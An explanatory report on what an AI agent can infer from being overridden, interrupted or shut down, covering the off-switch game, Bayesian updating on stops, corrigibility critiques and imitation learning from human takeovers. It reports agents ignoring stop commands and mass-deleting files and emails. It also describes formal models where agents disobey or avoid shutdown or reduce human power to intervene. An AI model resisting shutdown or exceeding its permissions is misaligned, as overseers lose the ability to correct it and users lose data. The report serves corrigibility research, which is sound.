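# What an AI agent should conclude from being overridden or interrupted

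## What an override is and why its meaning is uncertain

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as editing files or moving a robot arm. Its overseer is the person who can stop, correct or replace those actions, and an override is any act by which she prevents, stops, replaces or undoes what the agent does. Suppose an agent is tidying a disk and is about to delete a folder when its overseer presses stop. The agent knows that she stopped it, but not what she objected to, if anything, or why. The folder may hold the only copy of her accounts, or she may want to look inside it first. She may not object to the deletion but need the computer for something else, or she may have pressed stop by accident.

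*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through means the agent cannot tamper with. This definition covers what the stop mechanism must do, but an agent that continues with other work afterwards must still decide what the stop meant. Such interruptions are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it in around 9% of turns.

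Suppose that in the folder case, before the stop, the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the deletion would be good for the overseer and a 20% chance that it would be bad. Utility measures how good an outcome is for her. A good deletion has a utility of +10, a bad one −20, and leaving the folder alone 0. The expected utility of deleting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4, so the agent has reason to go ahead.

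Such confidence can be badly misplaced. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, a developer had Claude Code rebuild a test copy of a working environment. The copy contained 614 pointers to live files. While clearing up, the agent mistook them for ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted 48,218 live files along with about 7,300 it was meant to delete. This took just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), so an overseer would have had little chance to stop it.

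### The forms of override

Overrides differ in how much they let the agent observe. With a refused permission, the agent asks first and the action never runs. Anthropic uses file deletion as an example in its instructions for developers who build on Claude Code. Execution pauses until the person answers, and if the answer is no, the agent receives a message and may adjust its approach. The agent knows which action the person refused, and the person can also give a reason or suggest an alternative. Without a reason, the agent can learn very little from a refusal. In Anthropic's sample program, anything the user types other than "y" counts as a no. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code also denied some actions that the developer's application had allowed, because the application's reply lacked one field.

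An interruption stops the agent mid-task and may come without instructions on what to do instead. The agent may not even know it was interrupted. Before OpenAI's *fix* for Codex, the company's open-source coding agent, an interruption left no trace in the history that the underlying model reads. At the user's next message, the model could pick up the abandoned work and repeat it, even re-opening requests to merge code. Codex now adds a hidden note to the history, with instructions not to continue or repeat the work unless the user explicitly asks, and to check the current state before retrying because some commands may have partly run. The note also has a field for the reason, which contains the word "interrupted".

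An agent can't reliably tell why it was stopped from what it was doing at the time. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, a user asked for an update to a README, the text file that describes a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word, so the goal had not changed and only the method was wrong. In a test case from *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a user asks a web agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then interrupts to say that the journey should start somewhere else. The agent's earlier steps were reasonable when it took them. Anthropic found that some people stop Claude Code merely because it is slow.

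In a takeover, which robotics papers usually call an intervention, the overseer performs the next actions herself. She might move the folder to an archive, which gives the agent an alternative to compare with its own plan. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), a method for training robots from takeovers, records four things at every step: the situation, the robot's action, the person's action and the resulting situation. The person's entry is blank when she leaves the robot alone. In this setting, she has to decide whether to take over before she sees the robot's next action, so she relies on what she expects it to do and may step in to prevent a mistake it was not going to make.

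When an overseer reverses an action after the agent has taken it, what the agent can learn depends on what she restores. Claude Code lets users who rewind a session restore the files, the conversation, or both. The agent keeps the record of what it did if the overseer restores only the files, but loses it if she also rewinds the conversation. GitHub describes the same effect in the command-line version of its Copilot agent, where a rewind removes all later messages and actions from the session. An overseer can therefore undo an hour of work and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. A rewind does not always bring back a deleted folder, because Claude Code does not track changes made through shell commands, the usual way to delete one. Often the overseer also writes something. Pushback, meaning a message after the agent's turn that corrects or rejects its work or reports a failure, can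 be much more informative than the reversal itself. One user in *SWE-chat* reverted the agent's saved work and asked for a completely different approach, while another pointed to a data field that the agent had overlooked and left the goal as it was.

A shutdown ends the run, so the agent that was running can't conclude anything from it. In Copilot's command-line tool, for example, pressing Ctrl+C a second time within two seconds closes the session. Only a later session with access to the log, or the developers who train the next version, can learn from the shutdown.

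The overseer's choice among these forms is evidence of what she meant. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or explain, which suggests that stopping it served her purposes better than a correction would have. This inference needs some care because pressing a key takes less effort than typing a reason, and a person in a hurry may press the key whatever she thinks of the folder.

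### How far a stop should move the agent's belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Here, the probability that the deletion is good, given that the overseer stopped it, equals the chance that it is good and she stops it, divided by the total chance that she stops it.

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{stop})=\frac{P(\text{stop}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{stop}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})+P(\text{stop}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}$$

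The agent's own estimate gives P(good) = 0.8 and P(bad) = 0.2. The agent also needs the probability of a stop when the deletion is good and when it is bad. The stop itself doesn't supply these, so they come from the overseer model, which is the agent's assumption about how likely the overseer is to override in each situation.

Out of 100 deletions like this one, 80 are good and 20 are bad. A discerning overseer who stops 90% of the bad deletions and 5% of the good ones will stop 18 bad and 4 good, so about 18% of her 22 stops are of good deletions. A cautious overseer who also stops 90% of the bad deletions, but half of the good ones, will stop 18 bad and 40 good, so about 69% of her 58 stops are of good deletions.

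| Who or what pressed stop | Share of bad deletions stopped | Share of good deletions stopped | Chance that the deletion was good, after a stop | Expected utility of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing overseer | 100% | 0% | 0% | −20 |
| Discerning overseer | 90% | 5% | about 18% | −14.5 |
| Cautious overseer | 90% | 50% | about 69% | +0.7 |
| Random fault | same for both | same for both | 80% | +4 |

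So the same event can make the agent certain that the deletion was bad or leave its opinion unchanged. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses lightning to illustrate the random fault. Unlike a lightning strike, a person's decision to switch a robot off depends on how good the robot's action is for her.

Only the ratio between the two stopping rates matters. The discerning overseer is 18 times as likely to stop a bad deletion as a good one, and the cautious overseer 1.8 times. With these utilities, deleting stops being worthwhile once the chance that it is good falls below two thirds, and a stop lowers the chance that far only if the ratio is above 2. The cautious overseer's ratio falls just short. An agent that mistook her for the discerning one would swing from mild approval of the deletion to strong disapproval, on evidence that supports hardly any change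 of plan. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that a robot that adapts to a person's behaviour using a wrong model of her may end up with a worse idea of what she wants than a designer could have written down by hand.

The agent can't work out which of these two overseers it has by watching what she lets through. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that a decision not to step in is also evidence, which is true if the overseer was watching, but here approval means nearly the same thing from either one. The chance that a deletion was good rises to 97% after the discerning overseer lets it pass, and to 95% after the cautious one does. The difference is in their stops, so to tell them apart, the agent would need to know how often each of them stops deletions that later turn out to have been fine.

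One person's pair of rates also changes with the situation. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's own overseer model, a person is more likely to take over the more her preferred action improves on what she expects the robot to do, and less likely the more effort it takes to step in. In their example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, and people are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. An overseer might well be discerning about renamed files and cautious about deleted folders, where a mistake may be permanent.

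### Five readings

The main proposals for what an agent should conclude from an override differ in their assumptions about the overseer or about how the agent should learn.

- Stopping was better than going on, assuming that the overseer compares the two outcomes and mostly picks the better one.
- What she did instead was the right action, assuming that she acts well when she takes over and that the agent could have done the same.
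- Only this one thing was wrong, assuming that she is reliable about the act she stopped and has passed no judgement on the alternatives.
- She was unsure, assuming that people stop agents in order to look as well as in order to refuse.
- Nothing follows, assuming either that the override had no connection with the merits of the action or that the agent does better to keep overrides out of its learning altogether.

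The assumption about looking first has some support from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), in which participants sometimes stopped an agent pre-emptively, especially when they feared a mistake they could not recover from. The idea that nothing follows has a formal counterpart in work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, which *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies to drones. They define an interruption as a period in which a separate policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) controls the agent, after which the agent's own policy resumes. The definition does not depend on whether the agent's choice was good.

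### Complying now and learning for later

An override raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the agent should comply now, by leaving the folder alone, and the other is what it should learn for later about this folder and others like it. An agent can do either without the other. The note that Codex adds after an interruption is almost entirely about compliance, since the model is supposed to drop the work but isn't told why. In the cautious overseer's case, deletion still has an expected utility of +0.7 after the stop, so an agent that complied only when a stop had changed its mind would delete the folder anyway.

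Failing to comply with an override causes harm whatever the agent believes. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had tried to delete emails from her inbox despite an instruction to seek approval and repeated commands to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she said the agent had lost the instruction when it compressed its conversation history. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that she had to intervene physically after failing to stop it remotely.

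An agent can do harm by learning too little from an override or lose value by learning too much. Suppose the agent complies but mistakes a discerning overseer for a cautious one. The next time it meets a folder of exactly the same kind, with nobody watching, it deletes the folder, expecting +0.7 when the true average is −14.5. Now suppose a random fault stopped the agent and it took the stop for a deliberate judgment. It leaves the next such folder alone and forgoes +4. That loss is smaller, but the agent repeats it every time, and nothing bad happens that would reveal the mistake. By the fourth folder it has given up 16, more than the average loss from one wrong deletion.

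## The override as a sign that stopping was better

The simplest interpretation of an override is that stopping was better than continuing. This interpretation also has the most developed theory. It starts from the off-switch game, a model Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to work out when an agent has reason to leave its off switch enabled.

### The off-switch game

The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which is worth U to the overseer. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the overseer to either allow it, which is worth U, or switch the agent off, which is worth 0. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once, so an agent that does better by waiting has no reason to disable it. In the folder case, acting at once means deleting the folder without asking, and U is either +10 or −20.

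The result depends on these premises:

- The agent's only aim is to maximise the overseer's utility.
- The agent is uncertain what that utility is.
- Waiting costs nothing.
- The overseer knows what the action is worth to her, although she could not have written all her preferences down beforehand.
- She chooses rationally, which means that she lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise.

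The agent may be uncertain about the facts rather than her values. It may know that she wants to keep her accounts but not know that this folder holds the only copy.

With such an overseer, the agent can't lose by waiting, because she will allow the deletion if it is good for her and stop it if it is bad. Since waiting already gives the better expected result, the agent needs no separate rule to obey. Unlike this game, proposals to make an agent indifferent to shutdown give it no reason to treat a stop as evidence.

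### What waiting is worth

Let π(U) be the probability that the overseer lets an action worth U go ahead, and let E stand for an average weighted by the agent's beliefs. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], since the agent brings about U when she allows the action and 0 when she doesn't. Without her answer, the agent can only pick the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max{E[U], 0}. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference:

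$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

Deleting the folder at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A rational overseer allows every good deletion and stops every bad one, so waiting for her has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The gain from waiting, Δ, is therefore 4, and all of it comes from the 20% of cases in which she prevents a loss of 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the overseer is rational. It is positive whenever the agent is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad, though it shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent were 99% sure that the deletion was good, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting would be worth 9.9.

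The proof resembles a standard theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Under certain conditions, free information can't make a decision worse on average, because whoever receives it can still choose what they would have chosen without it. Here the information is the overseer's answer, which reveals whether U is positive or negative.

Δ belongs to a choice that the agent makes before any override, but it also bears on what the agent should think afterwards. As long as acting at once has a positive expected utility, a little rearranging gives

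$$\Delta=-P(\text{stop})\times\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{stop}]$$

So waiting beats acting only if the action's expected utility, given a stop, is negative. If an agent had good reason to wait for the overseer and she stops it, it must accept that stopping was better. A random fault gives the agent no such reason to wait. If the fault stops half of all deletions regardless of what the folders contain, waiting is worth only 2.

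### Overseers who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax the assumption that the overseer is rational. Their overseer is noisily rational, meaning she usually chooses the better option and errs mostly when little is at stake.

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The parameter β measures how noisy she is, in the same units as utility. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her decision approaches a coin toss. For the folder, the formula gives these values:

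| Overseer | Good deletions stopped | Bad deletions stopped | Value of waiting | Δ | Chance that the deletion was good, after a stop | Expected utility of deleting, after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (β = 0) | 0% | 100% | 8 | +4 | 0% | −20 |
| β = 10 | 27% | 88% | 5.4 | +1.4 | 55% | −3.5 |
| β ≈ 19 | 37% | 74% | 4 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| β = 40 | 44% | 62% | 3.0 | −1.0 | 74% | +2.1 |
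| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 2 | −2 | 80% | +4 |

At β = 10 the agent should still wait. Out of 100 deletions, this overseer stops about 22 of the 80 good ones and about 18 of the 20 bad ones, so a deletion that she stops is still 55% likely to have been good. Its expected utility is nevertheless about −3.5, because a bad deletion loses twice as much as a good one gains. The agent should conclude that stopping had the higher expected utility, but it should not record the deletion as a mistake, since it was probably right about the folder.

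At β = 40, waiting is worth about 3.0, less than the 4 from acting, so the agent stops deferring. It switches at a β of about 19, where the overseer stops bad deletions exactly twice as often as good ones, the same threshold that Bayes' rule gives.

An overseer with a given β makes fewer errors when the stakes are higher. If good deletions were worth +100 and bad ones −200, the same β = 40 overseer would stop over 99% of the bad ones and only 8% of the good ones, and the agent would wait for her. The formula therefore assumes that people judge best when the most depends on their judgment. It also excludes some plausible overseers. Because π(U) is above one half for every good action, a noisily rational overseer always allows most good deletions. No finite β fits the cautious overseer described earlier, who stops half of the good deletions and 90% of the bad ones. Waiting for her is worth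 3.6, so an agent that knew her habits would delete the folder without asking.

A toddler is the clearest case of an overseer too unreliable for an override to be a sign that stopping was better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive safely to school, and the toddler could hardly tell if something were wrong with its driving. They attribute the problem to the child's limited reasoning, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. The argument concerns whether to offer the switch, and it leaves open whether the car may disobey someone who has already pressed it.

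Both features of the toddler case appear in a formula that they derive for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which measures how fast the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's own best guess. The product |μ|P(C) is what the agent would expect to lose if the overseer's decisions were random. The term σ²E[π′(U)] offsets this loss, and is large when the agent is unsure and the overseer is sensitive to how good the action is. With the toddler, this term is small because σ² is small and π is nearly flat.

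*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces the bell curve and the noise formula with five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility if it is good and if it is bad, and how often the overseer decides correctly in each case. In the folder example, the agent already has the first three (80%, +10 and −20) and needs only the overseer's two rates of correct decisions. This reduction is exact when there is one good outcome and one bad, but with a range of outcomes it works only if the overseer errs as often when the stakes are large as when they are small. Suppose good deletions are worth +1 or +19, with equal probability. An overseer with β = 10 allows about 52% of the small gains and 87% of the large ones, so waiting yields an average of 8.5 per good deletion. Multiplying the average gain by the overseer's average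 rate of correct decisions gives only 7.0.

Even an unreliable overseer deserves attention if she would notice a disaster. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is a credible signal that going on may be catastrophic, and that the agent should therefore give more weight to rare, terrible outcomes. In the folder example, suppose 0.2% of such deletions would be disasters with a utility of −1,000, 79.8% would be good and the other 20% would be bad as before. Deleting then has an expected utility of about +2. The β = 40 overseer, whose stop was too weak to change the agent's mind before, is practically certain to stop a disaster. Her stop raises the probability of a disaster only to 0.4%, but that lowers the expected utility of deleting to about −2.1.

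Thorstad's argument requires an agent that cares about what people want and isn't badly confused about it. He thinks those who expect agents to fail this condition have yet to make their case. The argument also requires an overseer who can recognise the danger. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an overseer who lacks information that the agent has. In this model, even when the overseer is perfectly rational, an agent that serves her sometimes does best to avoid shutdown.

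It takes a lot from the overseer to guarantee that an agent of this kind will shut down whenever it should. One of the conditions that *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets for this guarantee is that she never requests a shutdown when continuing would have been better. The β = 10 overseer breaks this condition in 27% of good deletions, although her stops are well worth heeding on average.

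### Agents that are too sure

The incentive to wait disappears if the agent has no doubt about U. An agent certain that the deletion is worth +10 gets 10 by acting but only 7.3 by waiting for the β = 10 overseer. It would treat every stop as her mistake. With a rational overseer, it would be indifferent between acting and waiting, because it could predict her answer.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, generalises this to any agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in an override. Such an agent sees a person's power to intervene only as a risk to its goal, so it has some reason to reduce that power, whatever the goal is. Clark accepts that an agent that is truly uncertain of its objective would prefer to preserve that power, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough.

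Certainty that rests on a mistake is more dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a family of models in which an agent helps a person whose goals it has to infer. The off-switch game belongs to this family. In Carey's example, an action is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and the agent must find out which. One time in ten, a programming error flips a sign in the agent's reward function, so the agent treats the possible values as +2 and +54.

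Both possibilities now look good to the agent, so nothing the person does can make the action seem bad, and the agent ignores an instruction to shut down. The harmful combination occurs 5% of the time and causes an average loss of 2.5, while the highest possible payoff in the game is 2. In the off-switch game's terms, the faulty agent assigns zero probability to U being negative, so it sees no mistake for a shutdown to correct. Carey finds that a hard-coded shutdown, which works whatever the agent believes, brings the expected payoff back up to +0.9. This fix fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the shutdown works.

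Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their agent an initial belief about the overseer's utility. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead have the agent form that belief from evidence. The overseer first sends a message containing her choices between pairs of options. The agent uses these choices to estimate how much she values each option and how reliable that estimate is. It then considers a new option that might improve on the status quo, and may adopt it, do nothing or defer to her.

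The paper proves that deferring to a rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes misjudges options of similar value, deferring is never optimal for an agent with no uncertainty about her utility. An uncertain agent may do better by deferring, depending on how its uncertainty compares with her tendency to make mistakes. In 1,000 simulations where the agent saw 30 noisy choices, an agent that kept only its single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred.

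Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues for representing an overseer who errs as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. This representation makes no difference in a game with two answers, where any mistake is also the worst possible choice. A successor paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), shows that a person who must choose between options she cannot rank will look irrational to the agent, because she may choose differently the next time. An overseer who cannot rank free disk space against a record of old work might stop a deletion on Monday and allow a similar one on Friday. The agent would then discount her stops, although she had not misjudged anything.

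### Agents that do not value the answer

Good's theorem has conditions, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that AI agents will meet them. The agent must choose by expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because evidence is sometimes misleading. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule when the evidence arrives. Exact updating is generally too hard to compute, and Neth argues that any physical system should allow for some chance that its updating goes wrong. However small that chance, in some situations the agent will maximise expected utility by turning down free information.

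This shows that deference isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. Updating on a yes-or-no answer about one folder takes a line of arithmetic, but it is harder for an agent that has to maintain beliefs about everything a person cares about.

Neth's other objection applies even to an agent that values learning. The agent may doubt that the overseer's answer reflects her real preference, since she may misspeak or deceive herself, or the agent may mishear her. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to +90 to her, with every value equally likely, so he is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is perfectly reliable. If her answer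 is instead wrong with some fixed probability, whichever option she prefers, Rob does better to book without asking once that probability exceeds about 1.2%.

The threshold is low because Rob has little to gain by asking. For the folder, where the agent is less sure and a bad outcome is worse, the overseer could give the wrong answer up to a third of the time and waiting would still be worthwhile. Neth's figure also depends on Alice being equally likely to err whatever the stakes, so that she rejects a hotel worth +90 to her as often as one worth +1. If her mistakes follow the noisily rational formula, they cluster around hotels she barely likes or dislikes, and she can be wrong about 8% of the time before Rob should stop asking. Neth's general point still holds, because an agent can always be confident enough for a small error rate to outweigh the benefit of asking.

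The hotel case also reverses what happened with the folder at β = 10. If Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time and she says no, there is an 84% chance that she really dislikes the hotel. The booking still has an expected utility of almost +3, because she would dislike the hotel only mildly but might like it very much. The two cases show that to decide whether stopping was better, an agent needs to know how bad or good the action might have been, as well as the probability that it was bad.

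Neth distinguishes learning from deferring. An agent that learns hears the overseer's answer and then does what it thinks best, while one that defers gives up the option of acting against that answer. At a 2% error rate, Rob could ask, hear a no and book the hotel anyway, which is worth exactly as much to him as booking without asking. Good's theorem therefore supports listening to the overseer, but it supports doing as she says only if her answers are reliable enough.

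The game was attractive because designers would not have to specify a person's preferences correctly, since the agent would defer to her anyway. But if her signals can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior beliefs about what she wants, and Neth sees no reason to think those beliefs are easier to specify correctly than her preferences.

### The price of asking

The remaining premise is that waiting has no downside. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything unwelcome, but its owner would find it practically useless. An agent that tries not to waste her time will therefore sometimes act on an uncertain guess without asking, though it still shuts off when she tells it to.

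Δ is the largest loss of utility an agent should accept to get an answer. If asking about a folder lowers the overseer's utility by 1, the agent should ask a rational overseer, where Δ is 4, or one with β = 10, where Δ is about 1.4. If the agent is 99% sure of the deletion, it should not ask even a rational overseer, because Δ is then only 0.2. Benavoli and colleagues show that when sending messages reduces utility, an agent without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational overseer. They conclude that someone who wants to keep her supervisory role should not penalise the agent for asking.

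Asking an overseer fewer, broader questions tends to make her answers less reliable. Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when they judge long plans than when they judge single steps. An overseer can probably say whether one folder should be deleted, but might easily miss a bad step in a plan for clearing the whole disk. Asking about each step separately makes her answers more trustworthy, but she has to give more of them. Pausing for approval can also put an agent at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't pause. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether deference carries over to settings with several agents.

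A designer could make an agent defer more by making it less certain about what the person wants, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss of usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps. In that paper, the agent learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is safe, so its willingness to ask doesn't depend on doubt about what the person wants.

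### What a stop leaves open

In the off-switch game, the overseer compares the proposed action only with switching the agent off. If she stops the agent from deleting a folder, her decision can show that deleting it was worse than leaving it alone, but not which of the agent's other options would have been best. She might have wanted the folder archived, or only the duplicates inside it deleted.

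In a single round this makes no difference, because the agent gets no other chance to act. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds and give the agent two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The agent proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut off. The agent can correctly infer that this action was not worth taking, but it has learned nothing about the other one, which might be useful in the 99 rounds that remain. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore disobeys the instruction, even though its inference was correct. It stays on, skips a turn and proposes the other action.

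The agent no longer disobeys if the person has a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the agent off. A rational person who knows of something better for the agent to do will say "wait", so if she orders a shutdown instead, the agent can infer that none of its other actions was worth staying on for. A shutdown order is therefore stronger evidence that stopping was better when she could have said "wait". But "wait" doesn't identify the better action. The agent with the folder would still have to go through its alternatives one at a time, unless the overseer took over and moved the folder herself.

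## The override as a demonstration of the right action

When the overseer stops the deletion and moves the folder to an archive herself, she shows the agent what she prefers to do instead. The strongest conclusion the agent could draw is that archiving was the right action and that it should do the same in the same situation. Suppose archiving is worth +2 to her whatever the folder holds, because it keeps everything but frees little space. If she knows that the folder contains the only copy of her accounts, archiving is better than both leaving it alone (0) and deleting it (−20).

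This reading requires more assumptions than the previous one. The overseer must be right to object and must also choose a good action. The agent must have access to the information she used and be able to take the same action, and no equally good solution can conflict with hers. Robotics researchers have nevertheless relied on this reading for more than a decade because it solved a problem with learning from recordings.

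### Why recordings are not enough

The simplest way to teach a robot a task is to record a person doing it and train the robot to do what the person did in each recorded situation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. A skilled person rarely makes the robot's mistakes, so the recordings seldom show how to recover from them. *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of its own system, describes how these mistakes compound. When a robot puts its gripper in slightly the wrong place, the scene no longer quite matches the recordings, which makes a bigger mistake more likely, and the errors grow until the task fails.

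Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost of the learner's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, the task takes T steps, and each step costs at most 1. The first error can come at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps that follow, so the extra cost can reach T²ε. If ε is 0.1%, this limit is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for one of 200.

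Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), became the standard method of interactive imitation learning, in which a person watches the learner act and supplies corrections as it goes. It works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner attempts the task. In early rounds the expert may choose some of the actions, to keep a poor learner out of situations that will never matter later.
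3. For every situation that came up, the expert gives the action she would have taken.
4. The learner retrains on the data from all rounds so far.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the designer keeps the version that does best in a final check.

The learner now gets answers for the situations its own mistakes produce. If it errs with probability ε in those situations, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. With u = 1 and the same 0.1%, the limit is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200, so it grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

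The improvement depends on u. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, u stays small however long the task is. If she can't, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning. For example, she can't recover from permanently deleting a folder that the rest of the task needs.

Later theory has weakened the original argument. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that learning from recordings doesn't have to lead to growth with the square of the task length. Recordings alone achieve growth in proportion to length if the expert follows one fixed rule throughout, the learner can represent that rule, and training penalises the learner for giving the expert's actions a low probability. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can do better. This result counts whole recordings, however.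 *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts single labelled steps, and finds that interaction needs fewer of them when mistakes are easy to recover from.

Robot arms are a harder case because their actions vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in imitating such actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physically stable system. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), altering the learning procedure can't prevent this. As remedies, the paper studies having the robot commit to several actions at a time and collecting data from more situations. Corrections also add situations that ordinary recordings lack.

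Developers have also applied the idea to language-model agents, with a stronger model as the overseer. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the learner starts a task and the stronger model takes over and finishes it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, trained in a similar way, outperformed typical agents twice its size. The designers had already decided that the learner should copy the stronger model's actions, but it is uncertain whether an agent should learn to copy a human overseer's action.

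### Letting the overseer choose the moment

People find it hard to provide the action labels that DAgger trains on, because they must either choose actions that the machine doesn't carry out or share control with a learner that takes it back at random moments. A driver who turns the wheel and feels the car respond late tends to turn it further, and her overcorrection then becomes part of the training data. *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide when to take over.

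The overseer watches the learner drive. When she judges that the car has entered an unsafe position, she takes the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. The system records her actions only during these takeovers, adds them to the original recordings, and retrains the learner after each round. It also records the learner's uncertainty when she takes over, measured by the disagreement among several copies of its network. The average of the most recent quarter of these measurements serves as a danger threshold. In simulation, the learner collided 12 times less often when it started from situations below the threshold than from situations above it. So the timing of a takeover provides information beyond what the person does next.

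Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger learner had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger learner had one collision and left the road once, and the behaviour-cloning learner had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that this was too little driving to establish a difference between the methods.

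They also name two limits. The method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't recognise danger and react quickly, which would rule out using it on an agent that deletes tens of thousands of files in 100 seconds. The person also sees more than the learner does. In their tests, the driver could see the whole road, while the learner received only a few measurements, such as the car's speed and its distance from the lane edges. The learner may therefore copy the driver's action without access to the reason for it.

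### Good by assumption

More recent systems combine corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Physical Intelligence's account, describes training a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot attempts a task, an operator sometimes takes over, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers use these records to train a value function, a model that estimates how close a situation is to success. With it, they label each of the robot's actions positive or negative, depending on how much closer it brought the robot to success. The robot trains on all the actions and their labels, and when it is later put to work, the researchers ask it for positive actions.

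The system labels every correction by the operator as positive, regardless of how the value function would have scored it. Amin and colleagues call this "reasonable if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". They later explain that the assumption isn't quite true, because taking over disrupts the task, even experts' corrections vary in quality, and corrections don't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and trial and error for refinement. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same labelling rule to humanoid robots in shops.

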